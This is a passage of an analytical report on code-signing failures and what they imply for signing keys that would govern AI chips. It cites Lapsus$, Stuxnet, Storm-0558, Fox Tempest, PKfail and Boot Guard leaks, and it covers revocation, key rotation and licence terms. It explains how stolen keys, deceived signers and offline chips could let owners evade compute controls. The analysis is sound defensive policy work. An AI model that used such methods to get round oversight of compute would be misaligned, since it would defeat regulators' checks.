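In April 2026, Microsoft removed Windows' default trust in certificates from its cross-signing programme. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, blamed the programme for requiring driver authors to store and protect their own private keys, which led to abuse and credential theft, and for giving no assurance that the code was safe. Microsoft had closed the programme in 2021 and all its certificates had since expired, but Windows still trusted them in some situations.

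Under the new policy, Windows loads drivers that Microsoft has signed, plus those on an allow list of reputable cross-signed drivers. Microsoft compiled the list from two years of data on billions of driver loads. A Windows 11 computer starts enforcing the policy only after it has run for 100 hours and restarted three times without loading a driver that the policy would block. Loading one resets the count, so a computer that regularly uses an unlisted driver may never start enforcing the policy.

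A thief could still use the stolen keys in some ways. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, the allow list contains publishers as well as specific drivers. An entry for a publisher could admit any driver a thief signs with that publisher's key, unless Microsoft excludes the key. The policy also covers only drivers, so it doesn't stop ordinary programs signed with a stolen key.

### Did the keys for GPU firmware leak?

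No public evidence shows that the stolen certificates let anyone run altered firmware on Nvidia's GPUs. Windows checks these certificates on the host computer, but the GPU does not use them to check its firmware. Someone with the stolen keys could get a malicious driver onto a Windows PC and perhaps take over the whole machine, but the GPU would still reject altered firmware. The keys were also of little use against most AI data centres, which run Linux and do not use Windows certificates.

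Lapsus$ claimed to have firmware and documents about Falcon, and the published files reportedly contained both release and debug versions of Nvidia's firmware. Although this is different from losing the signing key, it is a serious loss because someone who can read the code may find a flaw in the signature check.

There is little direct evidence about the firmware keys. An anonymous commenter under AleksandarK's post, who had looked through the files but admitted to not looking closely, found Nvidia's signing program but doubted that the keys were there. Lapsus$ also asked Nvidia to issue firmware without the mining limiter, which suggests that it lacked the firmware key, since with the key it could have signed such an update itself and given it to miners. However, an official update would have reached more people. Neither point is evidence about the rest of the terabyte, which Lapsus$ may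 have kept, sold or never had.

### How Lapsus$ got into companies

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents, published a review of Lapsus$ and related groups in August 2023. The board found that the groups had broken into dozens of well-defended companies, mostly by simple means. They tricked employees into giving up passwords, bought stolen logins, bribed insiders and took over people's phone numbers, which let them receive the login codes that companies send by text message. Lapsus$ paid as much as $20,000 a week for access to one phone company's systems.

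The board urged companies to stop relying on text messages and voice calls for these checks and to move towards passwordless logins. Companies that used an app or a physical token for the checks had held up better. The review covers many attacks and doesn't establish exactly how the group entered Nvidia, but it gives a sense of how much skill was enough.

British police arrested several suspects, most of them teenagers, within weeks of the Nvidia theft. In August 2023 a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, then 18, had taken part in the group's attacks. Psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he had criminal intent. It also convicted a 17-year-old whom the press could not name. In December the judge gave Kurtaj an indefinite hospital order and the younger defendant an 18-month youth rehabilitation order. Kurtaj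 had continued hacking while on bail, when he was staying in a hotel under police protection. Without his laptop, he broke into the video-game company Rockstar Games using a phone, the hotel television and an Amazon streaming stick.

### Lessons for a workload-signing key

Nvidia could have avoided the worst of the leak by destroying the two private keys when the certificates expired. A computer needs only the public key to check an old driver, so everything Nvidia had signed by 2014 or 2018 would have kept working. An authority that signs AI workloads could replace its working key every few months and destroy the old one each time, so a thief would find only the current key. The chips would also have to enforce expiry dates without an exception for old code.

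A signing authority for AI chips would come under pressure to make an exception for old kernels. A laboratory may use a model every day that depends on kernels signed years earlier, and if the chips began to refuse them, the laboratory would have to get every one approved again. Microsoft faced the same complaint about printers and graphics cards, and eventually settled on a list of old drivers that Windows would still accept. A chip could likewise hold a list of fingerprints of old kernels, but the list would be far longer because AI software generates so many.

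The case is weaker evidence about how well a signing authority would guard its keys. Lapsus$ obtained the private keys as files, so copies existed outside any hardware security module. The rules for ordinary code-signing certificates permitted this in 2011 and 2015. Since June 2023 the certificate industry has required publishers to keep such keys in certified hardware, and a workload-signing authority would presumably do at least as much. A stolen login might still be enough to obtain a signature. Lapsus$ leaked email addresses and password hashes (scrambled passwords) for 71,335 Nvidia accounts, and other hackers cracked many of the hashes. The total probably includes former staff, since Nvidia had last reported a workforce of 18,975.

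The mining limiter is the closest parallel to a governed AI chip because it also restricted what customers could compute on hardware they owned. Miners had a financial reason to defeat it, and Lapsus$, a group of teenagers, saw enough demand to offer a bypass for sale. A limit on training large AI models would give companies and states a much stronger reason to pay for a stolen key, and would attract more capable thieves than Lapsus$.

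Those thieves would also be harder to catch. Lapsus$ announced its theft and published the keys, and defenders found the signed malware because its targets did not want it on their computers and security companies were looking for it. An AI chip owner who used a stolen workload key would want the forbidden program to run and would have no reason to send anyone a copy. An authority could look for misuse by having each chip record the signatures it accepts and comparing those records with its own records of the signatures it issued, but an inspector would have to visit any chips that never connect to a network to collect their records.

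## In what other ways do signing systems fail?

Lapsus$ obtained Nvidia's signing keys by copying files. Other attackers have tricked a signer into signing for them, and some device makers have given away private keys by mistake. These cases involve Windows software, email logins and PC firmware.

### Stolen keys

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, as ultimately meant to reprogram the controllers that run industrial equipment and hide the changes from operators. To do this, the worm installed Windows drivers that carried the signature of Realtek, a chip company. On 17 July 2010, the security firm ESET found another Stuxnet driver with the signature of a second company, JMicron. ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries* (2010) notes that both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, Taiwan.

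Nobody established at the time how the attackers got the keys. According to Kaspersky, another security firm, discussion focused on two possibilities, theft by malware or by an insider. Kaspersky's software had detected the JMicron driver only twice since 20 July, once in Russia and once in Ukraine, and such limited use of a stolen key leaves investigators little evidence.

Microsoft lost a far more powerful key, which was used to sign logins. When someone logs in to webmail, the service issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. Anyone with the signing key can forge a token for any user without a password. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with the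 Chinese state. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was getting old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service also accepted it for business and government accounts.

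Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses for how the key was stolen, including theft by an insider during its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company said publicly that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file a computer writes when it fails. By November it had told the board that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the public account until March 2024. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, or whether the group had taken other keys.

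The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft. Department staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The department had a reason to look because the stolen mail was its own, but the misuse of a chip key might have no victim with a similar reason.

On 31 March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in Axios, a widely used software library, and an automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran it. The process had access to the signing certificate and related material. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, mainly because of the order in which the steps ran, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party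 Tool Axios* (2026) reports a suspected link between the attackers and North Korea.

Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that malware from a different library had infected two employees' devices, and that the attackers had copied some credentials from the code repositories those employees could reach. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the affected repositories contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products. The company had been rolling out stronger controls since the Axios attack, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name after either incident.

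If an authority had let OpenAI sign its own kernels, OpenAI might have kept the kernel-signing key somewhere safer than the keys for its apps. But signing so many kernels would require automation, and the Axios attack reached OpenAI's certificate through automation.

### Signers deceived into signing

After Microsoft took over the signing of Windows drivers, attackers began applying for its signature. In 2021 Microsoft certified a driver called Netfilter that turned out to be a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in the operating system. In December 2022 it disclosed that criminals had abused several accounts in its hardware developer programme to get malicious drivers certified, and that it had found no break-in (Microsoft, 2022).

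The criminals used these drivers in networks they had already entered, partly to shut down security software, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft-Signed Malicious Drivers Usher In EDR-Killers, Ransomware* (2022). Microsoft suspended the accounts in early October 2022, after another malicious submission on 29 September. The problem extended beyond those accounts. Brandt (2023), in *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*, reports that his company, Sophos, had found more than 100 malicious drivers with signatures from Microsoft and others, some dating to April 2021.

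A newer scheme exploited Artifact Signing, Microsoft's cloud service for signing software, which requires developers to prove their identity. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks. The certificates it obtained lasted only 72 hours. From at least May 2025, the group, which Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign malware they uploaded to its website. One customer had the group sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer, then bought advertisements that directed people searching for Teams to it. Some victims ended up with ransomware on their networks.

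Fox Tempest created more than 1,000 certificates and hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the company revoked the certificates and acted against the service through a case it unsealed in a New York federal court on 19 May 2026. Short-lived certificates like these limit the damage from a stolen key, but Fox Tempest could request new ones, and it averaged nearly three a day over a year.

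Attackers can also target the signer's staff. On 2 April 2026 someone used the customer chat of DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, to send its support team malware disguised as a screenshot. It infected two computers. DigiCert found one infection the next day but missed the other until 14 April because the security software on that computer was malfunctioning. Support analysts could open customers' accounts and see the codes for collecting certificates that DigiCert had already approved. The attacker used this access to collect some of those certificates.

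DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*. It explicitly linked 27 of them to the attacker, and 11 of those had signed malware. These were extended validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks, but the real customers had already passed those checks.

A hardware security module would have done little to stop any of these attacks, since the attackers never needed the signer's private key. A chip authority would face the same problem when reviewing licence applications. Under Petrie's simplest licensing scheme, a smuggler with a convincing identity could email a list of device numbers and get genuine licences with valid signatures.

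### Keys that were never secret

Some private keys were never secret. PCs with Secure Boot check the signature on their startup software, and the Platform Key is the top key in that system. Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key can change which software the PC accepts.

American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, gave its customers sample code containing test keys and expected them to substitute their own. Some of the test certificates carried the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". *PKfail*, by the firmware-security company Binarly, found test keys in hundreds of products, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. AMI had shared the keys with many commercial partners, so the makers of these products were relying on a secret that other firms also had.

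In January 2023 somebody, probably an employee of a manufacturer, made one of the private keys public by posting source code that contained it to GitHub, a code-sharing site. A four-character password protected the file holding the key. The code stayed up until June, when AMI had it taken down (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*). *PKfail* (2024), a conference talk on the same research, reports that test keys also turned up in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

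Publicity seems to have helped, because by the time of their 2025 talk Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected firmware among that year's releases. The mistake would be easy to repeat on an AI chip. Engineers would need a test key to try out the signature check before the authority had made its real key. If the factory then forgot to replace the test key, the chips would still work normally and customers would notice nothing. Petrie's proposal to take apart a sample of finished chips would catch this if somebody compared the built-in key with the authority's.

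### Leaked keys that hardware cannot forget

Intel's Boot Guard protects a PC's firmware with a check that starts in the hardware. The computer maker signs the firmware with its own key and burns the fingerprint of the matching public key into fuses. Neither the owner nor an attacker can replace the fingerprint.

In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a computer maker, and stole about 1.5 terabytes of data, including private keys. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* reports that the leak included firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Intel responded that computer makers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these were not Intel's own signing keys. But Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) cites Binarly's finding that one of the leaked keys also protected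 devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller brands. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* argues that the leak affected products from several manufacturers, including Intel.

Nobody can rewrite the fuses, so machines that trust a leaked key will trust it for as long as they last. Matrosov and Pagani say this is why devices in use today are still vulnerable to leaks from years ago. A governed AI chip with a fixed public key would have the same problem unless its designers built in a way to retire the key.

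Clevo, which makes laptops that other brands sell, leaked its Boot Guard private keys by including them in its own update packages, according to CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). Matrosov and Pagani list eleven affected pieces of firmware, most of them for Gigabyte laptops, with one released as late as February 2025.

Binarly's *BRLY-2025-002* (2025) explains that to attack one of these laptops, someone with the key must also be able to write to the chip that stores its firmware, either by getting hold of the machine or by exploiting another flaw. This requirement protects laptop owners from distant strangers, but it would not protect a regulator from the owners of AI chips, who have the machines in their own buildings.

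Signature checks have also failed through errors in their design, with no lost key and no deceived signer.

### How common are these failures?

The best measurements cover PC firmware. Binarly searched about 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found keys that were not meant for production in about 10% of them, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. Users of its free public checking service uploaded 12,662 images, of which 1,258, also about 10%, had untrusted keys. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to upload images, though the two figures agree closely. Both figures count firmware images with a bad key, not machines that were attacked.

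The only figures for deceived signers are totals, such as Fox Tempest's 1,000 certificates. Calculating a rate would also require the number of certificates that Microsoft issued to honest customers over the same period. A rate would be hard to apply to AI chips anyway. Hundreds of companies sign PC software and firmware, so some will be careless. A chip authority might have only a few keys and a much larger budget for guarding each one, but it would also attract more skilled thieves.

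### What a thief gains from each kind of key

How much a theft matters depends on what the key can do. One way to judge is to compare the world after the theft with a world in which nobody had built the scheme. On that measure the four powers rank as follows, starting with the least harmful to lose:

1. **Approving programs.** A GPU today runs any kernel its owner loads. A thief with the workload-signing key could make governed chips do the same, which mostly returns them to their present condition.
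2. **Approving an amount of work.** Chips today have no allowance, so a stolen licence key also restores the present situation, though smugglers might pay more for it.
3. **Approving firmware.** A thief could alter chips that belong to other people, and spy on or sabotage their work. Nvidia's firmware key already carries this risk, but a governance scheme would give more people a reason to steal it.
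4. **Ordering chips to stop.** A thief could shut down chips that would otherwise have kept running. Unless a vendor has quietly built in such a command, nobody can steal this power today, because it does not exist.

The two lowest places on this list assume that governments would have allowed the sale of the same chips without the locks, which may not be true. Suppose a government allows the sale of 100,000 chips only because they need a new licence every thirty days. If the buyer gets the key that signs the licences, it has 100,000 unrestricted chips when it would otherwise have had none. Signing a month's licences for all of them would take 100 seconds on a computer that makes 1,000 signatures a second. A thief who had only a stolen login to the authority's HSM would have to request the 100,000 signatures there, where an auditor might notice them.

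The workload signature ranks last, although the worst documented damage from signing failures came from similar signatures, those on ordinary programs and drivers. Stuxnet's drivers helped it reach industrial controllers, and Fox Tempest's customers spread ransomware. In both cases the attackers used the signatures to get code onto other people's machines, whereas a stolen workload key would mostly help chip owners run code on their own chips.

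An exception could arise if data centres came to treat a workload signature as proof that a program was safe. They might then drop other precautions, and a thief could trick them into running signed malware, as Fox Tempest's customers did to people looking for Teams. The authority could reduce this risk by saying plainly that it checks for prohibited uses and does not vouch for security.

The ranking also assumes that a key can do only what its owner intended, and Storm-0558's break-in shows that this can be wrong. The group used a Microsoft consumer key to open a cabinet secretary's mailbox, which that key should not have been able to do. Separate keys for chips limit the damage from a theft only if the chips enforce the separation. If a chip's firmware had a comparable flaw and accepted the workload key where it should have required the firmware key, the least harmful theft on the list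 would become one of the worst.

The firmware cases fit the third place reasonably well. MSI, Clevo and the makers of the PKfail devices exposed other people's computers, and some will stay exposed until their owners throw them away. Binarly showed that an attack with a PKfail key works, but the accounts of these leaks name no victims, perhaps because an attacker still had to reach each machine. AI data centres usually guard their machines better than laptop owners do, but they run thousands of identical chips, and an attacker who got into the system that distributes updates could alter many at once.

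No documented case involves a stolen stop order, so its top ranking rests on reasoning and on what has happened when honest companies withdrew trust. DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) describes a faulty update to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, that treated trusted DigiCert certificates as malware and removed some of them from customers' computers. Microsoft corrected the error with another update, which was supposed to restore the certificates automatically. In a forum thread titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a developer complained that he woke up to find OpenAI's Codex app in his Mac's bin, and blamed a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about the Axios compromise.

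Honest signers can also hold back when acting would do too much damage. In July 2024 DigiCert found an error in how it had checked who controlled some web domains, and told customers it would revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert's *Delayed revocation of 1910322* (2024) records that the company allowed up to 120 hours instead, after discussing the impact with others in the industry. A thief with a stop-order key would not give customers extra time, and would probably use the key when it would do the most damage.

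An authority that relied only on expiring licences would not create this weapon, because a thief who copied the licence key could not use it to stop a chip. An attacker would instead have to prevent the authority from issuing licences, for example by taking its servers offline. The shorter the licences, the sooner chips would stop. If licences lasted thirty days, their expiry dates were evenly spread and chips held no spares, a ten-day outage would stop a third of the chips. With twelve-hour licences, as in the calculation for Petrie's off-switch design, every chip would stop on the first day.

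## Can a stolen key be withdrawn once the chips are in use?

After a key is stolen, the authority has to make chips that left the factory years ago stop trusting it. The owner of a PC or phone normally wants this, since the thief is a stranger, and will install the necessary update. But the owner of a governed AI chip may be the person using the stolen key. Most ways of withdrawing a key depend on sending the device something new, which such an owner can keep off the chip. Expiry is the exception, because the end date is already in the certificate, but it only works if the chip has the right date.

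### Expiry and the clock

A chip that takes the date from its host computer will accept whatever date the owner sets. To enforce an end date against its owner, the chip needs its own clock that keeps running when the machine is off. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components that chip-based rules may need.

Petrie's chip licences use a cycle counter instead of a clock to limit how long each licence lasts, but the counter can't be used to check whether the certificate behind the signature has expired.

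The authority could send the chip a signed message with the current date. The message would have to include a random number from the chip, or the owner could replay an old message. The chip would also have to refuse to work without a recent message, or the owner would never request one. The message would then function as a licence, and the authority would have to protect the key that signs it as well.

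### Revocation lists and online checks

An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires. It can publish the revocation in a signed list of serial numbers that devices download, or through a server that devices query about one certificate at a time. Both methods need a connection, and someone has to decide what a device does when it can't get the list or reach the server.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *The Broken Shield* that Windows 7 and Windows 10 trusted a signed program when they could not check whether its certificate had been revoked, although the industry's rules said to treat such a program as unsigned. This is a reasonable choice for a laptop that may be offline. A chip with the same rule would trust a revoked key for as long as its owner kept it offline. With the opposite rule, chips would stop working whenever the revocation server or their connection to it failed.

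Kim and colleagues also measured how quickly issuers acted. They took the addresses of 215 revocation lists from 145,582 code-signing certificates and checked the lists daily from April to September 2017. When a certificate appeared on a list, they looked for malware signed with it and checked when antivirus programs had first detected that malware. Industry rules gave issuers seven days after a report to revoke a certificate, unless its owner had a good reason for delay. Revocation came between one day and 1,553 days after the first detection. The median delay was 38 days, but the average was 171 because a minority of cases took years.

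These figures leave out certificates that nobody revoked during the study. To estimate how many there were, the researchers borrowed a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one sample contains 100 certificates, another contains 50, and 10 appear in both, the total is probably around 500. They calculated that, at any time, at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates were in use for signing malware, on average 2.7 times as many as they had seen.

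The lists themselves were unreliable. Thirteen were unavailable throughout the study, and one was hosted on a web domain that had lapsed and was for sale. Issuers also removed 278 revoked certificates from their lists. One issuer said its system had been dropping certificates once they expired, which is a mistake with signed software because a timestamped program can still pass signature checks after its certificate expires.

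The study is old, and it covers commercial issuers with many thousands of customers. A chip authority would have few certificates and could revoke one within hours of learning about a theft, though it might take much longer than those issuers did to discover one.

### Which signatures to cancel

Revoking a certificate also affects the honest programs that its owner signed. Suppose an authority signs 1,000 kernels a month from January to June with one working key. A thief copies the key at the start of April, and the authority finds out at the end of June. It can date the revocation in three ways:

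- From January, chips reject all 6,000 honest kernels along with the thief's.
- From April, chips reject everything the thief signed and 3,000 honest kernels, and keep the 3,000 from before the theft.
- From the end of June, chips keep all the honest kernels and everything the thief has signed so far.

April is the best cutoff, but the authority has to know that the theft happened then. Microsoft never found out when Storm-0558 obtained its signing key. The chips also need a trustworthy timestamp on each kernel, which means trusting a second signer. A timestamp only proves when a signature existed, so a thief can also get a genuine timestamp.

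Kim and colleagues found that issuers usually picked a later date so that legitimate software would stay valid. Of 891 certificates revoked this way, 45 had a date that was too late, by as much as 1,019 days, which left 250 malicious files valid. A summary at the front of the paper gives higher counts of 62 certificates and 402 files.

An authority that kept a record of every kernel it approved could, without guessing, cancel the old key completely and sign the 6,000 legitimate kernels again with a new one. Every data centre would then need the new signatures before its chips rejected the old ones.

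### Blocklists, key slots and counters

A blocklist, which names bad files one by one, is suited to cases where a signer approved a file by mistake or its legitimate software turned out to have a flaw. In 2023, malware called BlackLotus bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 PCs by exploiting flaws in older start-up programs. The signatures on those programs remained valid until Microsoft revoked them, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026).

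Blocklists take up memory, and PC firmware has little of it. In 2020 a flaw called BootHole led the industry to block 150 files and three certificates. The developers of shim, the small Linux start-up program that Microsoft signs, calculated that this used about a third of the space that PCs typically set aside for the list. If a thief kept signing new files, blocking each one could soon fill the rest.

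Chip designers can prepare for a theft by building in spare keys. For example, the factory could burn the fingerprints of four root public keys into each chip, with a fuse beside each one. If someone steals key A, the authority sends a signed order to blow the fuse beside A, and the chip then rejects everything that depends on A. The chip doesn't need a clock to carry out the order, and nobody can reverse it. PCs with leaked Boot Guard keys had no spare keys.

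The designer has to decide which key may sign the order to retire a key. If any key can retire any other, a thief who has copied key A can use it to retire B, C and D, and the chips will then accept only A's signatures. Letting each key retire only itself is safer. The authority can still retire A, because it still has the original.

The order also has to reach the chip. The authority could attach it to every new licence, but an owner with the stolen key can make their own licences and will never load one of the authority's. Petrie notes that in a related design, burning this kind of fuse takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, which an owner might be able to cut off.

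Version counters use fuses in a similar way. Each firmware release has a number, and a chip that has installed release 8 rejects release 7, even though release 7 has a valid signature. This stops owners from going back to an old release with a known flaw. Petrie's numbered licences rely on the same idea, and he estimates that 2,000 fuse bits would be enough for a licence every day for five years.

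As with licence numbers, a thief with the key can sign a release with a higher number. If the thief chose the highest number the chip can record, the chip would reject every later legitimate release.

### Replacing a key takes another key

After withdrawing a key, the authority needs a new one. Chips accept a new public key only if a key they already trust has signed it, since otherwise anyone could install their own. A new working key needs only a certificate from the root key, but replacing a key stored in the device is much harder.

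PCs have several levels of stored keys. As Microsoft (2025) explains, the firmware holds an allow list and a blocklist that determine which start-up software can run. Changing either list takes a signature made with a Key Enrollment Key, and most PCs have one that belongs to Microsoft. To replace that key, Microsoft needs a signature made with the Platform Key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer.

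### Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 certificates

The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in 2026. The certificate for Microsoft's Key Enrollment Key expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot loader on 19 October. Nearly every Windows PC had relied on them, so the switch to new ones was one of the largest key replacements ever attempted. Microsoft could plan it years ahead because nobody had stolen the keys.

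Microsoft began distributing replacement certificates, dated 2023, in 2024. Manufacturers included them in many PCs built since that year and in almost all PCs shipped in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). For older machines, Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate deployment guide and tools* announced a gradual rollout through the monthly Windows updates, starting in October 2025. Microsoft grouped PCs by firmware version and updated a group automatically once enough similar machines had updated successfully. Some PCs needed new firmware from the manufacturer first. PCs running versions of Windows that no longer received updates would not get the new certificates unless their owners had joined an extended support programme, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026).

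Microsoft originally told customers that all Windows devices must have the new certificates before the old ones expired. When the June deadline passed, a "meaningful number" of PCs were still waiting for them, according to Windows Latest, and in July Microsoft said it would keep installing the certificates over the coming months. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported that Microsoft had held the update back from some PCs because it was failing on them, and that older machines without support from their manufacturer might never get it.

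Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) describes a question session that Microsoft held for administrators on 15 July. One administrator managed about 3,700 PCs with a team of three. The update settings had failed on about 500. Of roughly 2,800 PCs that the team had processed, about 30 had locked their disks and needed a BitLocker recovery key, a long code that unlocks an encrypted drive. The organisation had stored the keys, so the team lost time but no data. Microsoft said the certificate update should not cause this, and blamed unusual settings or firmware. The rollout was still under way in November, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026).

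PCs that missed the deadline kept working. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says they still start and install ordinary updates, but can't get new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the blocklist. Secure Boot doesn't reject a program just because its certificate has expired. This kept millions of PCs usable, but it also means that anyone who stole the private key behind the 2011 boot-loader certificate could still sign start-up software for them. PCs with only the old Key Enrollment Key need blocklist updates signed with that key, which Microsoft can no longer issue.

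Even a PC with the new certificates trusts the old ones until somebody blocks them. Microsoft needed this overlap to avoid breaking machines, but after a theft it would give the thief more time. A chip authority would have some advantages over Microsoft, because data centres contain thousands of identical chips and have staff to maintain them, but some owners might not want the replacement.

A device that misses a key replacement can also lose the usual way of getting it. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*, published in October 2026, concerns the certificates that PCs use to recognise genuine Windows Update servers, some of which expire in May and June 2027. PCs that have not installed the new certificates by then will be unable to connect to the service that distributes them, and an administrator will have to download the update separately. An AI data centre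 with no internet connection would always have to install new keys this way.

### If a thief has the root key

A thief with the root key can certify a new working key, with any expiry date, every time the authority cancels one. Unless the chips hold a spare root key, they will accept any order from the thief that they would accept from the authority.

Petrie's off-switch design hardwires the public key into the chip, so after a theft neither the authority nor the thief could stop the other from issuing licences for as long as the chips lasted. If the chips could instead accept a new public key signed with the old private key, the authority and the thief would race to install one. If the thief won, the authority could no longer issue valid licences, and honest owners would depend on the thief to keep their chips running.

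Using a different key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage. If a million chips were divided evenly among twenty keys, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 chips. This helps only if the authority stores the keys separately, since someone who got into a single vault containing all twenty could unlock all million chips.

He also proposes mixing several types of security block on one chip. Some would check a signature, and others would check for a secret that the factory had shared with the authority. He intends this to protect the chip against flaws in any one type of cryptography, but it would also help against theft. A thief with the signing key still couldn't pass the blocks that check for the shared secret, provided the authority stored the two separately.

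Without such precautions, the authority can only put a new root key into chips it has not yet made. It would have to find the chips already in use and replace them, or wait for them to wear out. Petrie's calculations assume a working life of five years. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find, and their owners would have the most use for the stolen key.

### How long should certificates and licences last?

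Since 1 March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and software companies, has limited new code-signing certificates to 460 days of validity, down from 39 months. The rule wouldn't apply to a chip authority, which would issue its own certificates, but it shows what the software industry now considers practical.

If a thief is equally likely to copy a working key on any day of a certificate's lifetime, and nothing but expiry stops the thief from using it, the key stays usable for half that lifetime on average. That is 230 days under the new limit and about 590 under the old one. For expiry to be quicker on average than the 38-day median delay that Kim and colleagues measured, a certificate would have to last less than 76 days.

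An intruder who stays inside the authority's network can get more than the average use out of each new key by copying it on the day it comes into use. The thief's licences can also outlast the key that signed them. If the certificate and the licences both last 30 days, the thief can sign a final batch just before the certificate expires, and smuggled chips will run for about 45 days after the theft on average. With one-year licences they would run for about 380 days. In Petrie's off-switch design, each block adds a new licence to whatever allowance it has left, so the designer would also have to cap the total to stop the thief from loading several years of work in one afternoon.

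Short licences also make an outage at the signer worse. If licences last T days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, a D-day outage stops a fraction D/T of the chips, or all of them if D is at least T. The table compares this with the risk from a stolen key.

| Term | Average time a stolen working key stays usable, if its certificate lasts this long | Share of chips that a three-day stoppage halts, if licences last this long |
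|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 100% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 3.3% |
| 365 days | about 183 days | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that chips hold no licences in reserve. If operators could renew a week early, a three-day stoppage would halt nobody, but each owner could also keep running its chips for a week against the regulator's wishes. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. A company that loaded all its licences on the same day could lose all its chips at once, and losing a tenth of a cluster can interrupt a training run that uses all of it. In Petrie's design, a block's allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so any chip that restarted during the stoppage would stay off. He recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

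A signer can also disable devices by accident. On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working worldwide because the certificate for part of their PC software had expired. Oculus had left out the timestamp that would have kept the signature valid. The fault also disabled the program that normally installed updates, so customers had to download and install a repair themselves.

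Firefox users had a similar problem on 4 May 2019, when a certificate that Mozilla used to sign add-ons for its browser expired. Firefox began switching off add-ons, including ad blockers and password managers, and users of the standard version could not turn off the signature check. Mozilla still had its root key, so it could certify a replacement without re-signing thousands of add-ons. It first sent the new certificate through a channel meant for experiments, which reached only users who had left that feature on. It released a corrected version of the browser the next day. In the same situation, an AI data centre without an internet connection would need someone to bring the new certificate in.

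A signer that refuses to renew licences has the same effect as one that breaks down, except that it can choose whose chips stop. If renewal dates are evenly spread, the owner's chips stop after half the licence term on average, which is 15 days for 30-day licences and about six months for one-year licences. Shorter terms limit what a thief can do with a leaked licence key or working key, but not with a leaked root key. They also let the signer, or anyone who can give it orders, shut down an honest owner faster.

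## What can a state force a signer to do?

A state can order a signer to act, so unlike a thief it doesn't have to get past the signer's defences. The staff who guard the key must then obey the order or break the law. The order might require the signer to sign something, hand over the key, refuse or revoke a signature, or keep another order secret. A state can also avoid the need for an order by secretly buying the signer.

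None of the best-documented cases concerns AI chips. They involve a phone, an email service, bank websites, cloud backups and cipher machines.

### Sign this

On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on Syed Rizwan Farook's work iPhone. Apple would also have had to sign the software, because iPhones reject code without its signature. Farook and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI had the phone and a warrant to search it, but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Pym issued the order without first hearing from Apple, according to Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016).

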